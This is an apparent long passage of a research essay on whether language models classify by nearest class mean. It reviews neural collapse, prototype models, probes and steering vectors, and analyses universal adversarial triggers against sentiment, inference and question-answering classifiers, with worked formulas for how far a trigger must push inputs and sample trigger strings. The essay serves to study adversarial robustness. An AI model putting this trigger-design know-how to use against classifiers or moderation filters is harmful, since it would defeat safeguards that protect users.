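Wu and Papyan's largest model was small even by the standards of 2024. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured 14 pretrained models from three families (GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5) with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao divided the variance of their hidden states into three parts:

- context, meaning differences between the passages that lead to the same token, such as all the ways of leading up to "cake";
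- token identity, meaning differences between the means of tokens in the same category, such as "cake" and "bread";
- category, meaning differences between ten broad groups of tokens, which Abrahao formed by running k-means on the token means.

In 13 of the 14 models, context accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance, token identity for 4% to 13%, and category for 4% to 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where category accounted for 28% and the category means lie almost on a straight line.

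The hidden states in these models do not gather tightly around category means. Abrahao also generated random clouds of points with the same overall shape as the token means but no linguistic structure. K-means separated the real data only 1.1 to 1.75 times as well as these clouds. This is a demanding comparison, because the categories help give the real data the shape that the random clouds copy. Still, it suggests that clusters in a model's hidden states are weak evidence that the model has prototypes.

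The nearest-class-mean rule can still work when classes are widely spread. Suppose two class means lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the members of the first class are at (1, 10) and (1, −10). Each member is 10 units from its own mean and about 10.2 from the other, so the rule labels both correctly. If real categories look like this, a string whose internal state fell on the class mean would lie where few real texts do.

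Abrahao argues that much of the spread can never disappear, because the model needs it to make predictions. Take a category with two tokens, "he" and "she". The model computes the scores of both tokens from the hidden state, so two contexts with the same hidden state must produce the same preference. If one context calls for "he" and another for "she", their hidden states have to differ. Abrahao proved a lower limit on the spread for categories of this kind:

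D ≥ 16 × q(1 − q) × I / R².

D is the average squared distance of the hidden states from the category's mean, q is the average probability of "he", and I is the information, in nats, that the context gives about the choice between the two tokens. R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the tokens' weight vectors. If the tokens are equally common, with I = 0.5 and R = 1, D must be at least 2. The proof covers only categories with two tokens, and the lower limit on D is loose. It directly constrains the variance along the line that separates the two tokens' scores, and that variance was typically 21 times the minimum.

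Abrahao found no consistent relationship between a model's size and the share of variance between categories, which seems to conflict with Wu and Papyan's finding that spread falls as models get larger. The two studies used different classes and models, but their results may also differ because of the units of measurement. The standard measure divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their means. Wu and Papyan divided by the squared distance again to give more weight to classes that are hard to tell apart. If every hidden state doubled in length, the standard measure would stay the same, but theirs would fall to a quarter. They also found that class means get longer as models get wider, so some of the fall in spread may only reflect longer vectors. A measure of the same type produced a false trend in an earlier version of Abrahao's work.

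Abrahao raises a similar problem for claims that class means form the regular shape of neural collapse. Some studies support this by showing that the average cosine between class means is close to −1/(C − 1). But vectors measured from their own average add up to zero, and if they are also the same length, their average cosine is exactly −1/(C − 1) however they are arranged. Papyan and colleagues avoid this problem by also showing that the individual angles become equal.

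The amount of category structure also changes during training. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) trained small transformers on invented languages. In one language, an input such as "dark red, small circle" always has the label "red circle". Early in training, the hidden states for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue squares. With enough training, this similarity faded in the larger models, and the hidden states grouped only by label.

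In the Pythia language models, by contrast, the share of variance that lay between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps and then fell to about 6%. It later partly recovered in four of the six models that Abrahao followed. Zhao and colleagues note that their own models trained repeatedly on the same examples, while language models mostly train on fresh text. By the same reasoning, a film-review classifier that makes many passes over its labelled reviews is more likely to show neural collapse than a general-purpose language model.

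### A language model built around prototypes

Another way to find out whether language models need prototypes is to build some in. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, did this with a design called PRISM. It is an ordinary transformer up to the last layer, where it has a bank of learned prototype vectors p_i. For each hidden state *z*, the model computes the cosine similarity with every prototype and keeps only a few of the highest positive values, a_i. The hidden state is then the sum of a prototype part and a remainder *r*:

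*z* = *r* + sum over the active prototypes of a_i p_i.

The output layer W, which turns a hidden state into a score for each token, is linear. The scores therefore split up in the same way:

W*z* = W*r* + sum over the active prototypes of a_i (W p_i).

This shows how much each prototype contributes to each candidate token. In one example, the model has to continue a sentence about fixing something broken "with a little". One prototype mainly raises the score of "bit", another raises the scores of "help" and "work", and a third raises those of "love" and "care".

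During training, extra penalties pull each prototype toward the closest real hidden state, and each hidden state toward its closest prototype. In a small model trained on TinyStories, these penalties raised the average similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state from 0.18 to 0.99. The prediction loss rose only slightly, from 1.244 to 1.251. Larger versions, with up to 1.6 billion parameters, were at worst 2.5 percentage points less accurate than comparable ordinary models.

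PRISM does use its prototypes. Removing them from the small model raised the loss by 8.1, while removing the remainder raised it by only 0.6. But PRISM isn't a nearest-class-mean classifier, because most predictions combine several prototypes, and each prototype represents a group of similar contexts rather than a label such as "negative review".

The loss barely changed, so a model can predict text about equally well with or without tidy prototypes. Good predictions therefore give us no reason to assume that an ordinary model has them. Ley and colleagues also tried to add prototypes to an ordinary model after training. In the best version, the average similarity was only 0.47 from each prototype to its closest hidden state, and 0.26 from each hidden state to its closest prototype. The second figure was 0.87 for the model that had prototypes from the start.

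The likely reason is that prototype training changes the rest of the network too. Similarity between hidden states two layers before the end predicted fairly well which prototypes they would later share in the model trained from scratch, but much less well in the ordinary model. The researchers added prototypes to the ordinary model after its hidden states had formed, and then trained only the output layer, the prototypes and, in some versions, a small adapter. Retraining the whole network might close more of the gap.

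### Finding concepts with class means

Even if ordinary models have no tidy prototypes, class means can still reveal a lot about what their hidden states contain. Researchers often test for a concept with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on a model's hidden states. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. They gave the LLaMA-2 models these statements, averaged the hidden states for each group, and took the difference-of-means direction

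θ = μ_true − μ_false.

This method is called mass-mean probing. The probe scores a new statement by θ·*h*, which is equivalent to the nearest-class-mean rule when the threshold is halfway between the means. It was about as accurate as logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe. Pushing hidden states along its direction also had a greater effect on whether the model treated statements as true than pushing them along the logistic regression direction.

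Marks and Tegmark also used a version that accounts for how the hidden states vary within each class. It replaces θ·*h* with θᵀΣ⁻¹*h*, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction. This amounts to choosing the nearest mean by Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where members of a class vary a lot. Suppose two classes have means at (0, 0) and (2, 2), each with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A point at (5, 0) is closer to (2, 2) by Euclidean distance (3.6 against 5) but closer to (0, 0) by Mahalanobis distance (0.5 against 2.0). A string could therefore be near a class mean by one measure and far from it by another.

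Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, used the same distance to detect harmful requests to chat models. They averaged the last-token hidden states of safe requests and of unsafe requests separately, and called the two averages prototypes. For a new request, the method compares the distances to these prototypes at several layers and combines the results with learned weights. With hidden states from OLMo2-7B, it averaged an F1 score (which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms) of 90.2 across eight test sets. WildGuard, the best of the separate safety models in the comparison, scored 88.9.

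These results show that class means can separate broad concepts such as truth and harmfulness, not just next tokens. But the means depend on which examples the researchers choose. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements was nearly opposite for statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one number is smaller than another. Pooling the two sets would largely cancel these differences and leave the means for "true" and "false" close together. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions were aligned.

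### Concepts without a useful centre

Some concepts may have a shape that a single mean describes badly. In 2025, Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that a category such as "animal" corresponds to a simplex, the general name for shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. According to Abrahao's summary, the simplexes lie in the space of the vectors that a model uses to score output tokens, and different levels of a hierarchy occupy directions at right angles to each other. Moving a vector from "plant" to "animal" in such a hierarchy would not determine which animal it represents. The simplex has a well-defined centre, but no particular animal needs to lie there.

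In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Their interventions suggested that models use these circles in problems such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 1, their mean is the centre of the circle. The mean is then farther from Monday (1 unit) than Tuesday is (0.87 units), and it carries no information about any particular day.

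The mean of the days could still help to distinguish days from other kinds of word, but an attacker who wanted the model to answer "Tuesday" would gain nothing by aiming for it. Whether a class mean is useful therefore depends on the decision the model has to make.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Features often occur together, so a probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model's answer depends only on feature A, but feature B has the same value as A in 95% of texts. A probe that detects only B will predict the model's answer 95% of the time, but changing B without changing A won't change the answer.

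*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) analyzes this gap mathematically by comparing the change in output that a probe implies with the change that an intervention produces. One source of the difference corresponds to omitted-variable bias, in which one variable is credited with the effect of another that was left out. The two can also differ because the model's response is nonlinear, so a large change in the hidden state has a different effect from many small ones.

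To reduce this risk, Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on both affirmative and negated statements. A probe trained only on true statements such as "Beijing is in China" and false ones that mismatch city and country might detect how closely the two names are associated, not whether the statement is true. Negation separates association from truth, because "Paris is not in France" pairs a city with its own country but is false. Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the hidden states, which gives stronger evidence than probe accuracy alone.

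Those interventions show that a direction between class means can affect a model's output, but not that closeness to either mean matters. To test that, researchers could move a hidden state toward the mean of its class while keeping its position along the difference-of-means direction fixed. This should raise the model's confidence in the category if the model uses a prototype, but leave it unchanged if the model uses only the direction.

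## If a model did classify by nearest class mean, what could one fixed string do?

The evidence that language models classify by nearest class mean is mixed, but the rule is simple enough that we can calculate exactly what a trigger could do to a model that followed it. The calculation yields predictions about real triggers, though most of them also follow from rival explanations. It also shows that the best trigger may lie well beyond the prototype.

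### The same shift for every input

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label positive reviews as negative. Let w be the vector from the positive (source) mean μ_S to the negative (target) mean μ_T, and let D be its length. A review's position along w is

p = (*h* − μ_S)·w / D.

This puts the source mean at 0, the target mean at D and the midpoint at D/2. Expanding the squared distances gives

‖*h* − μ_S‖² − ‖*h* − μ_T‖² = 2D(p − D/2).

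The left side is positive when the review is closer to the target mean, so the rule labels the review negative exactly when p is greater than D/2. Now suppose the trigger adds the same shift to every hidden state, and that this shift moves each one a distance a along w. A review ends up with the negative label if

p + a > D/2.

Movement at right angles to w makes no difference. If the positions of positive reviews follow a normal distribution around the source mean with standard deviation σ, the share that end up with the negative label is

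flipped share = Φ((a − D/2)/σ).

Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. With D = 4, the midpoint is at 2 and the formula gives these results:

| Shift along w (a) | Broad class (σ = 1) | Tight class (σ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | less than 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 69% | 98% |
| 3 | 84% | more than 99.99% |

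The figures for the broad class include the 2% of positive reviews that the model would have got wrong anyway.

A trigger usually flips either almost all of a tight class or almost none of it, because the members all cross the midpoint at about the same shift. Tightness therefore helps the attacker only if the trigger is strong enough. Flipping 95% of reviews takes a shift of 2.4 for the tight class and 3.6 for the broad one. Flipping 10% takes a shift of 1.7 for the tight class but only 0.7 for the broad one.

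Real classes may not be this tidy. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) describes the nearest-class-mean rule as rather weak on data that do not group around their mean. Suppose half of the positive reviews sit at position −1 and half at position 1, perhaps because they cover two genres. Their mean is still 0, but any shift between 1 and 3 flips half of them, so a stronger trigger within that range flips no more reviews.

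*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) studies two normally distributed classes with the same spread and an attacker who can move each input by a limited amount. The best classifier in this setting is linear, and the attacker gains nothing against it by choosing a different shift for each input instead of moving every member of a class by the same vector. With D = 4, σ = 1 in every direction and shifts no longer than 1, the paper's formula gives an error rate of 16%, matching the table.

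Bhagoji and colleagues also found that the best shift need not point along w if the attacker's limit has a different shape from the data, for example if it caps the change to each entry of the vector. A three-token limit probably has a very different shape from the data, so even the best available trigger might move reviews partly at right angles to w.

### What happens when researchers add a constant shift

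Researchers can test the assumption of a constant shift directly, because they often add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this with Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between hidden states for answers that matched a behaviour and hidden states for answers that did not. It therefore runs from one class mean to the other, so a = D and the formula above becomes

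flipped share = Φ(D/(2σ)).

The share of inputs that the string would flip depends only on the ratio D/σ. It would flip 98% of inputs at a ratio of 4 and 69% at a ratio of 1. Braun measured this ratio, known as the discriminability index, and found that steering had larger and more reliable effects on behaviours with better separated classes.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), however, reports that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. A model that applied the rule at the layer where w is added could never respond by moving away from the target, because adding w raises every input's position by D. Later layers must therefore do something more complicated than compare the hidden state with two means.

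Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, also found that one vector can have very different effects on different inputs. A trigger has even less reason to produce a constant shift, since attention can change its effect from one review to the next. Suppose the shift along w varies normally from review to review with standard deviation τ, independently of the review's starting position. The formula then becomes

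flipped share = Φ((average shift − D/2) / √(σ² + τ²)).

For the tight class, an average shift of 2.5 flips 98% of reviews if the shift is constant, but only 69% if it varies across reviews with τ = 1. A trigger can therefore work inconsistently even against a very tight class.

### A trigger mixed with the input

A trigger consists of tokens, and the model usually has to combine them with the tokens of the input. A simple way to represent this is as a weighted average:

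new state = (1 − α) × *h* + α × *t*.

Here *t* is the trigger's vector and α is its share of the mixture, between 0 and 1. Under mean pooling, if the review's token vectors don't change, α is the trigger's share of the tokens.

Attention mixes in the same way. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) derives the formula for prefix tuning, a technique that places trainable vectors in front of the input at each attention layer. The output of an attention layer is then

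(1 − λ) × (output from the input alone) + λ × (output from the prefix alone),

where λ is the share of attention that the prefix receives. The same algebra applies to the tokens of a trigger. If 3 trigger tokens and 30 review tokens have equal attention scores, the trigger receives 3/33, or 9%, of the attention. But attention weights grow exponentially with the scores. Raising each trigger token's score by 2.3 multiplies its weight by ten, which brings the trigger's share to 50%.

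*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) points out that λ tends to be large when the prefix is long relative to the input and small when the input is long. In its experiments, longer prefixes changed the model's attention pattern more. This is a reason to expect that longer triggers will work better and that triggers will work less well on longer reviews.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix cannot change the relative attention among the input's tokens within one attention layer. In the formula, the prefix multiplies the weights of all those tokens by the same factor, 1 − λ. A trigger therefore cannot shift attention from "excellent" to "slow" in a review within that layer. It can in later layers, because the vectors for both words already carry some of the trigger's influence.

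### Why the best trigger overshoots the prototype

If the trigger's vector has position q along w, a review at position p ends up at (1 − α)p + αq. An average positive review starts at 0, so it flips if αq > D/2, or

α > D/(2q).

A trigger on the target mean has q = D and needs α above 1/2, so it must outweigh the whole review. A trigger twice as far from the source mean needs α above only 1/4. Under mean pooling, the three-token trigger added to the 30-token review has α = 1/11, so it must lie more than 5.5 times as far from the source mean as the target mean does. With ten trigger tokens, α rises to 1/4, and the trigger must lie more than twice as far.

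For normally distributed reviews, the share that flip is

Φ((αq − D/2) / ((1 − α)σ)).

With D = 4, σ = 1 and α = 1/4, this gives:

| Position of the trigger alone | Average review after the attack | Flipped share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the target mean) | 1 | 9% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% |
| 12 | 3 | 91% |

A string exactly on the prototype would make a poor trigger. The string at 12 works ten times as often, although on its own it is 8 units from the negative mean, twice as far as an average positive review. Like Barsalou's ideal diet food, it is far from its category's average. The reviews it flips still end up between the two means, at 3 on average.

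A researcher who measured only the string's distance from the negative mean would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use prototypes. A better test would also measure how far out the string lies along w and how much weight it carries in the mixture. Captured attention isn't a separate explanation in this model, because it can raise that weight, and a string with more weight doesn't need to lie as far out along w.

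The available tokens limit how far out a string's hidden states can go. Many models also rescale hidden states to a standard length between layers, which limits them further. If no string can overshoot the class mean by much, an attacker has to use a longer string or one that captures more of the model's attention.

### More than two classes

*Online Open World Recognition* (2016) notes that the nearest-class-mean rule assigns the whole space to some class and cannot recognise an input of an unknown kind. A string can be unlike anything in the training data and still receive a confident label. With only two classes, a string that pushes an input towards the target class therefore cannot push it so far that it loses the target label.

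With more than two classes, the string may move an input into a third class's region. After a very large shift in any direction, the nearest mean is the one farthest in that direction. A trigger can therefore move inputs arbitrarily far along w and still have them classified as the target only if no other class mean lies farther along w than the target's. The regular geometry of neural collapse meets this condition for every pair of classes, because all the other means project onto the midpoint between source and target.

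If the target category lies between two others, however, a shift can be too large. Suppose the means for negative, neutral and positive reviews lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2, so the neutral region runs from −1 to 1, and the attacker wants positive reviews to be labelled neutral. If σ = 1, the best constant shift is −2, which moves the positive mean onto the neutral mean and succeeds for 68% of positive reviews. A shift of −4 succeeds for only 16%, because most of the reviews are then labelled negative.

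Aiming at the centre is therefore the right strategy when a category has others on either side. A language model choosing its next token has tens of thousands of classes, so an attacker would probably have to aim more carefully than against a two-way sentiment classifier. Sideways movement, which doesn't affect the attack when there are only two classes, can also push an input into another class's region.

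### Real members lie far from their own mean

The distances so far are only along w, but hidden states have hundreds of dimensions. If each of 768 entries varies with a standard deviation of 1, a typical member lies about √768, or 27.7, from its class mean. Wu and Papyan similarly measure a class's spread by adding up the variance over all the entries, so a class can have a large total spread and still be narrow along w.

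With D = 4 as before, a positive review at position 0 on w and 27.7 units off to the side is 27.7 from the positive mean and 28.0 from the negative one. A shift of 3 along w flips its label but reduces its distance from the negative mean by only 1%, to 27.7, which is about as close as typical negative reviews are. A string exactly on the negative mean would be far closer to it than any real review.

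Anyone claiming that a trigger lies "near" a prototype therefore needs to compare the trigger with real members of the class. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which would change the numbers but not the need for this comparison.

Research on certified robustness, which looks for guarantees that no small change can alter a label, has made this geometry precise. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, give two ways to calculate how far an input can move before its label changes. With one prototype per class, the exact distance to the boundary is

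(‖*h* − μ_T‖² − ‖*h* − μ_S‖²) / (2D).

A simpler guarantee, which works for many other measures of distance, is half the difference between the two distances:

(‖*h* − μ_T‖ − ‖*h* − μ_S‖) / 2.

The review above is at an exact distance of 2 from the boundary, so a trigger that shifts it by less than 2 cannot flip it, whatever the direction. The simpler formula guarantees a distance of only 0.14. The two formulas agree when the input lies on the line between the means, but the simpler one greatly underestimates the distance for inputs far from that line. Reviews that are farther from the boundary need a larger shift to flip.

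These guarantees apply to movement in the space where the prototypes lie, not to changes in the input. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) connect the two in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. If the network stretches distances by at most a factor of L, a guarantee for hidden-state movements smaller than ε also covers input changes smaller than ε/L. With ε = 2 and L = 10, any input change smaller than 0.2 is safe. Without a limit on L, a tiny input change could move the hidden state any distance.

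Their experiments on images suggest this problem is serious. On handwritten digits, a prototype classifier trained to limit the stretching kept 52.9% accuracy under a strong attack. The accuracy of all the models without that training, including one with prototypes, essentially collapsed. So whether a trigger can reach a prototype depends heavily on the layers before the prototype comparison.

Prototypes seem to give text classifiers some protection. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, compared ordinary classifiers with versions that decide by their distances to several learned prototypes. An attack that substitutes words in film reviews succeeded 99.9% of the time against an ordinary BERT classifier and 79.8% of the time against the prototype version. Tighter clustering and fewer prototypes made the models less robust. One possible reason, suggested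 by the calculation for tight classes, is that an attack strong enough for one member of a tight class is strong enough for nearly all of them. But Sourati and colleagues fitted their attacks to individual texts or transferred them from other models, so the results are weak evidence about universal triggers.

### Why success cannot reveal a centre

Even if a trigger flipped every review, as the formula predicts, this wouldn't show that the model uses class centres, because with two classes the nearest-class-mean rule is also a linear rule.

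Conversely, any linear rule for two classes is also a nearest-centre rule. Any point on one side of the boundary and its mirror image on the other can serve as the centres, because every point on the boundary is equally far from both. If the boundary is the vertical axis, the centres could be (−1, 0) and (1, 0), or (−10, 7) and (10, 7). Both pairs produce identical labels, so no amount of data about which triggers succeed can identify the centres.

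More classes help only if there are enough of them. *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams* (2022) considers a linear classifier that gives class *k* the score v_k·*h* + b_k. This is exactly a nearest-centre rule with centres v_k/2 if

b_k = −¼‖v_k‖².

If the condition fails, the classifier still compares squared distances to these centres, but it also favours some classes by a fixed amount. Adding the same vector to every v_k changes all the scores equally, so the labels stay the same. If the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions, some choice of this vector almost always removes the fixed advantages. Almost any linear classifier with ten classes and 768 dimensions is therefore a nearest-centre rule for some set of centres, though these need not be the class means.

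With 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, there are far too many conditions to satisfy in this way, so whether a model's choices match a nearest-centre rule is an empirical question. Wu and Papyan's test is even stricter, because they used measured class means rather than choosing the centres that fitted best.

A model's confidence can provide information that its labels don't. The prototypical networks of Snell and colleagues compute probabilities from squared distances to the class means. If D is the distance between the source and target means, and p is how far an input has moved from the source mean toward the target mean, the log-odds for the target against the source are 2D(p − D/2). These keep rising as the input moves past the target mean. An ordinary linear classifier does the same, so both can be most confident about strings far past the target mean.

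Prototype theory's exponential rule calculates similarity from plain distance. If each category's probability is proportional to its similarity and β = 1, an input exactly on the target mean has a 98% probability of belonging to the target when D = 4. Moving the input farther out along w leaves the probability at 98%, while moving it 10 units sideways lowers it to 68%. Under a linear rule, the sideways move would not change the probability. Researchers could distinguish the two rules by moving hidden states and recording the model's probabilities, but not by counting flipped labels.

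*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that the decision boundary is strongly curved along the shared directions behind universal image patterns, which allows very small patterns to fool a classifier. This curvature is not evidence against prototypes in the hidden states. A nearest-class-mean boundary between two classes is flat in the space of hidden states, but it can be curved in the input space because the layers in between bend the space.

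### What to look for in real triggers

The calculation also predicts when a trigger should transfer to another model. Rotating all of a model's hidden states leaves every distance unchanged, and enlarging them multiplies a, p and D by the same factor. A trigger that flips a review in one model will therefore flip it in any model whose hidden states differ only by rotation and scale, provided the trigger's shift is rotated and scaled in the same way.

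A trigger may fail to transfer even if its effects in two models partly match. Suppose it moves reviews 3 units straight along w in one model, but 3 units at an angle of 60 degrees to w in another. The shift along w falls to 1.5, and success drops from 84% to 31% for the broad class and from nearly 100% to 2% for the tight class. Successful transfer would not prove that models share centres, though, because models can also respond alike because of the data. Tan and colleagues found that how easily a behaviour can be steered depends mostly on the dataset and not on the model.

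The table lists five predictions of the prototype explanation and whether its rivals make them too. Only the fourth clearly distinguishes a centre from a direction, and it does not follow from the nearest-class-mean rule alone. With two classes, a string works under that rule if it lies far enough along w, however far it is from the target mean. Prediction 4 also assumes either that the string mostly determines the input's representation, as it does when it is the whole input, or that other classes surround the target.

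| | Prediction | Single direction | Words correlated with a label | Captured attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success falls with an input's starting distance from the boundary | Also predicts this | Also predicts this | Only if the input keeps some influence |
| 2 | A strong trigger covers narrow categories more easily than broad ones | Also predicts this, for categories narrow along that direction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
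| 3 | Longer strings do better | Also predicts this | Also predicts this | Also predicts this |
| 4 | Triggers lie near the target mean | Does not predict this | Possible, if words common in a class lie near its mean | Does not predict this |
| 5 | Models with similar geometry share triggers | Also predicts this, if they share the direction | Also predicts this, if they learned the same correlations | Possible, if they distribute attention similarly |

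## Do triggers against text classifiers spell out the typical features of a class?

We can read the words in a trigger and check whether they are typical of a class such as "negative". If the prototype explanation is right, a trigger that makes a classifier label reviews negative might consist of words and phrases common in negative reviews. Wallace and colleagues, who named universal triggers in 2019, barred sentiment words from their search, so their triggers couldn't simply be lists of openly negative words. The words they found instead depend partly on the classifier and partly on the search method.

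### A search that favours extreme words

Testing every possible replacement for every trigger word would take too long, so Wallace and colleagues used a shortcut from *HotFlip* (2017), an earlier attack on text classifiers. They compute the gradient *g*, a vector that shows how the average loss over a batch of reviews changes as the embedding of a trigger token moves. If the current token has the embedding *e* and a candidate has the embedding *e*′, the estimated change in the loss is

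(*e*′ − *e*)·*g*.

The search then tries the candidates with the most negative values and keeps those that work best.

The term *e*·*g* is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on *e*′·*g*. Suppose *g* is (−1, 0), so the loss falls as the embedding moves to the right. A candidate at (5, 3) scores −5 and a candidate at (2, 0) scores −2. The search picks (5, 3), even if the words of the target class cluster around (2, 0), because the score depends only on how far a candidate lies in that direction.

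Because *g* is an average over many reviews, the search also favours words that push toward the target label in almost any context. These are likely to be words strongly associated with one label in the training data. A word such as "the" occurs about equally often in both classes, so training does little to make the classifier respond to it.

The sentiment triggers fit this description better than they fit the idea of a typical review. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur an average of 14 times in the training reviews, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. Very common words such as "the" inflate the second figure, but 14 is still low. The classifier may have seen "fiennes" so rarely that a few bad reviews were enough to make it treat the word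 as negative.

For the opposite attack, the search found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. "Comedy" is typical of positive reviews. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the three most frequent words in positive reviews, excluding function words and words such as "film". But Blutarsky is a character in the film *Animal House*, and few reviews of any kind are likely to mention him.

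Some triggers aren't words. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a classifier that builds its word vectors from characters, and the four characters "u^{b" cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. This string seems unlikely to be a typical feature of negative reviews, or even a word that happened to occur in them.

Song and colleagues looked for triggers that read more like English. Their best eight-word trigger against positive reviews, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut accuracy from 89.00% to 26.95%. Wallace and colleagues' search cut it to 15.51% with a less natural string of the same length. The fluent trigger does look like a collection of unpleasant features, although accidents and empty windows have little to do with film criticism. Much of the strangeness of "zoning tapping fiennes" may therefore come from a search method that did not require readable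 text.

### Words that give away the label

Triggers are easiest to explain in natural language inference, where a classifier reads a premise sentence and a hypothesis sentence and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis. In their main result, accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. The word "championship", for example, made one classifier label 98.4% of these pairs neutral.

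The explanation lies in how people wrote the dataset. The writers saw a description of a photograph and had to invent sentences that were true, possibly true or false. An easy way to write a false sentence is to say that nobody is there or that everyone is asleep. Wallace and colleagues measured such habits with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ].

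The score is zero if the word and the label are unrelated. Suppose a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the pairs whose hypothesis contains "nobody" are. The score of "nobody" for contradiction is log(0.9/0.333), or about 1.

All ten triggers they list for contradiction, including "sleeping", "cats" and "zombies", ranked in the top 3% of words by this score. The researchers picked "tv" by its score alone, and it cut one classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%.

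The word "tv" is a statistical feature of contradictions in this dataset, but contradiction is a relation between two sentences, so no single word can be a good example of it. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which classifiers that never saw the premise still reached 67% accuracy. These classifiers could not have been comparing the sentences, so they must have relied on cues like "tv".

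Contradiction pairs were much harder to attack. The most damaging words lowered accuracy on them by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the classifier. These words made one classifier label contradictions as neutral and predict entailment even less often than before. Wallace and colleagues suspect that triggers toward entailment fail because classifiers recognise entailment partly by the words the two sentences share, and a fixed trigger cannot share words with every premise. If they are right, entailment may still have a class mean, but one that no short string can reach.

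Question answering is harder to explain by word counts. Wallace and colleagues attacked a model that answers questions by selecting words from a paragraph. They placed a false answer in front of each paragraph, surrounded by words that their search had chosen. For "where" questions the false answer was "new york", which fooled the model 16.9% of the time on its own and 46.7% with the chosen words around it. When they chose the surrounding words by PMI instead, the best trigger from twenty attempts succeeded 19.9% of the time.

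The chosen words seem to make the false answer look like the right type of answer. The same words worked slightly better around "los angeles" (49.2%), and a related trigger succeeded every time when the researchers shortened the question to "where?". Word order also mattered, especially for "why" questions, where shuffling the words cut the success rate from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%. This is closer to recognising a pattern than to reacting to one word. But the model outputs a position in a paragraph rather than a label, so it isn't clear which class mean the trigger would approximate.

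### Class impressions

Singla and colleagues come closest to extracting a summary of a class from a classifier. They start with a string such as "the the the" and use the same kind of search to make the classifier as confident as possible that the string belongs to a given class. They call the result a class impression. The method uses no real reviews, so an impression comes entirely from the classifier and its vocabulary.

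The impressions for sentiment are easy to read. One for the positive class is "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall eye-catching captivating aptitude artistry passion". One for the negative class begins "spiritless ill-constructed ill-conceived". When Singla and colleagues searched for triggers using the impressions instead of real reviews, the results were almost as good.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Trigger found with real reviews | Accuracy after | Trigger found with impressions | Accuracy after |
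|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | 93.6% | worthless endurance useless | 9.6% | useless endurance useless | 9.6% |
| Negative to positive | 80.3% | kid-empowerment hickenlooper enjoyable | 7.9% | compassionately hickenlooper gaghan | 8.1% |

Singla and colleagues say that they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary for the triggers, but "useless" and "enjoyable" evidently got through.

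An impression can replace real reviews in the search for a trigger even if it doesn't resemble them. If a classifier's score is linear in the embeddings, the gradient is the same for every starting text, so a caricature of a positive review will lead to the same trigger as a real one. The result is therefore good evidence that different texts share a gradient direction, but weaker evidence that impressions are typical of their class.

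Singla and colleagues' impressions are also poor candidates for a class average because they are generated by searching for the string with the highest confidence, and under a linear rule confidence keeps rising far beyond the class mean. No real review consists of ten superlatives in a row. An impression is more like Barsalou's ideal diet food than an average member of the class. On the inference task, where the impressions are unreadable lists of words, Singla and colleagues describe them as "generally far away from the training data".

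They also plotted the words from the impressions with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The words formed a distinct cluster for each class. This shows that the classifier treats the two vocabularies differently, but the search selected the words for that difference. Showing that the clusters lie at the centres of the classes would also require plotting real texts and using a method that preserves distances better.

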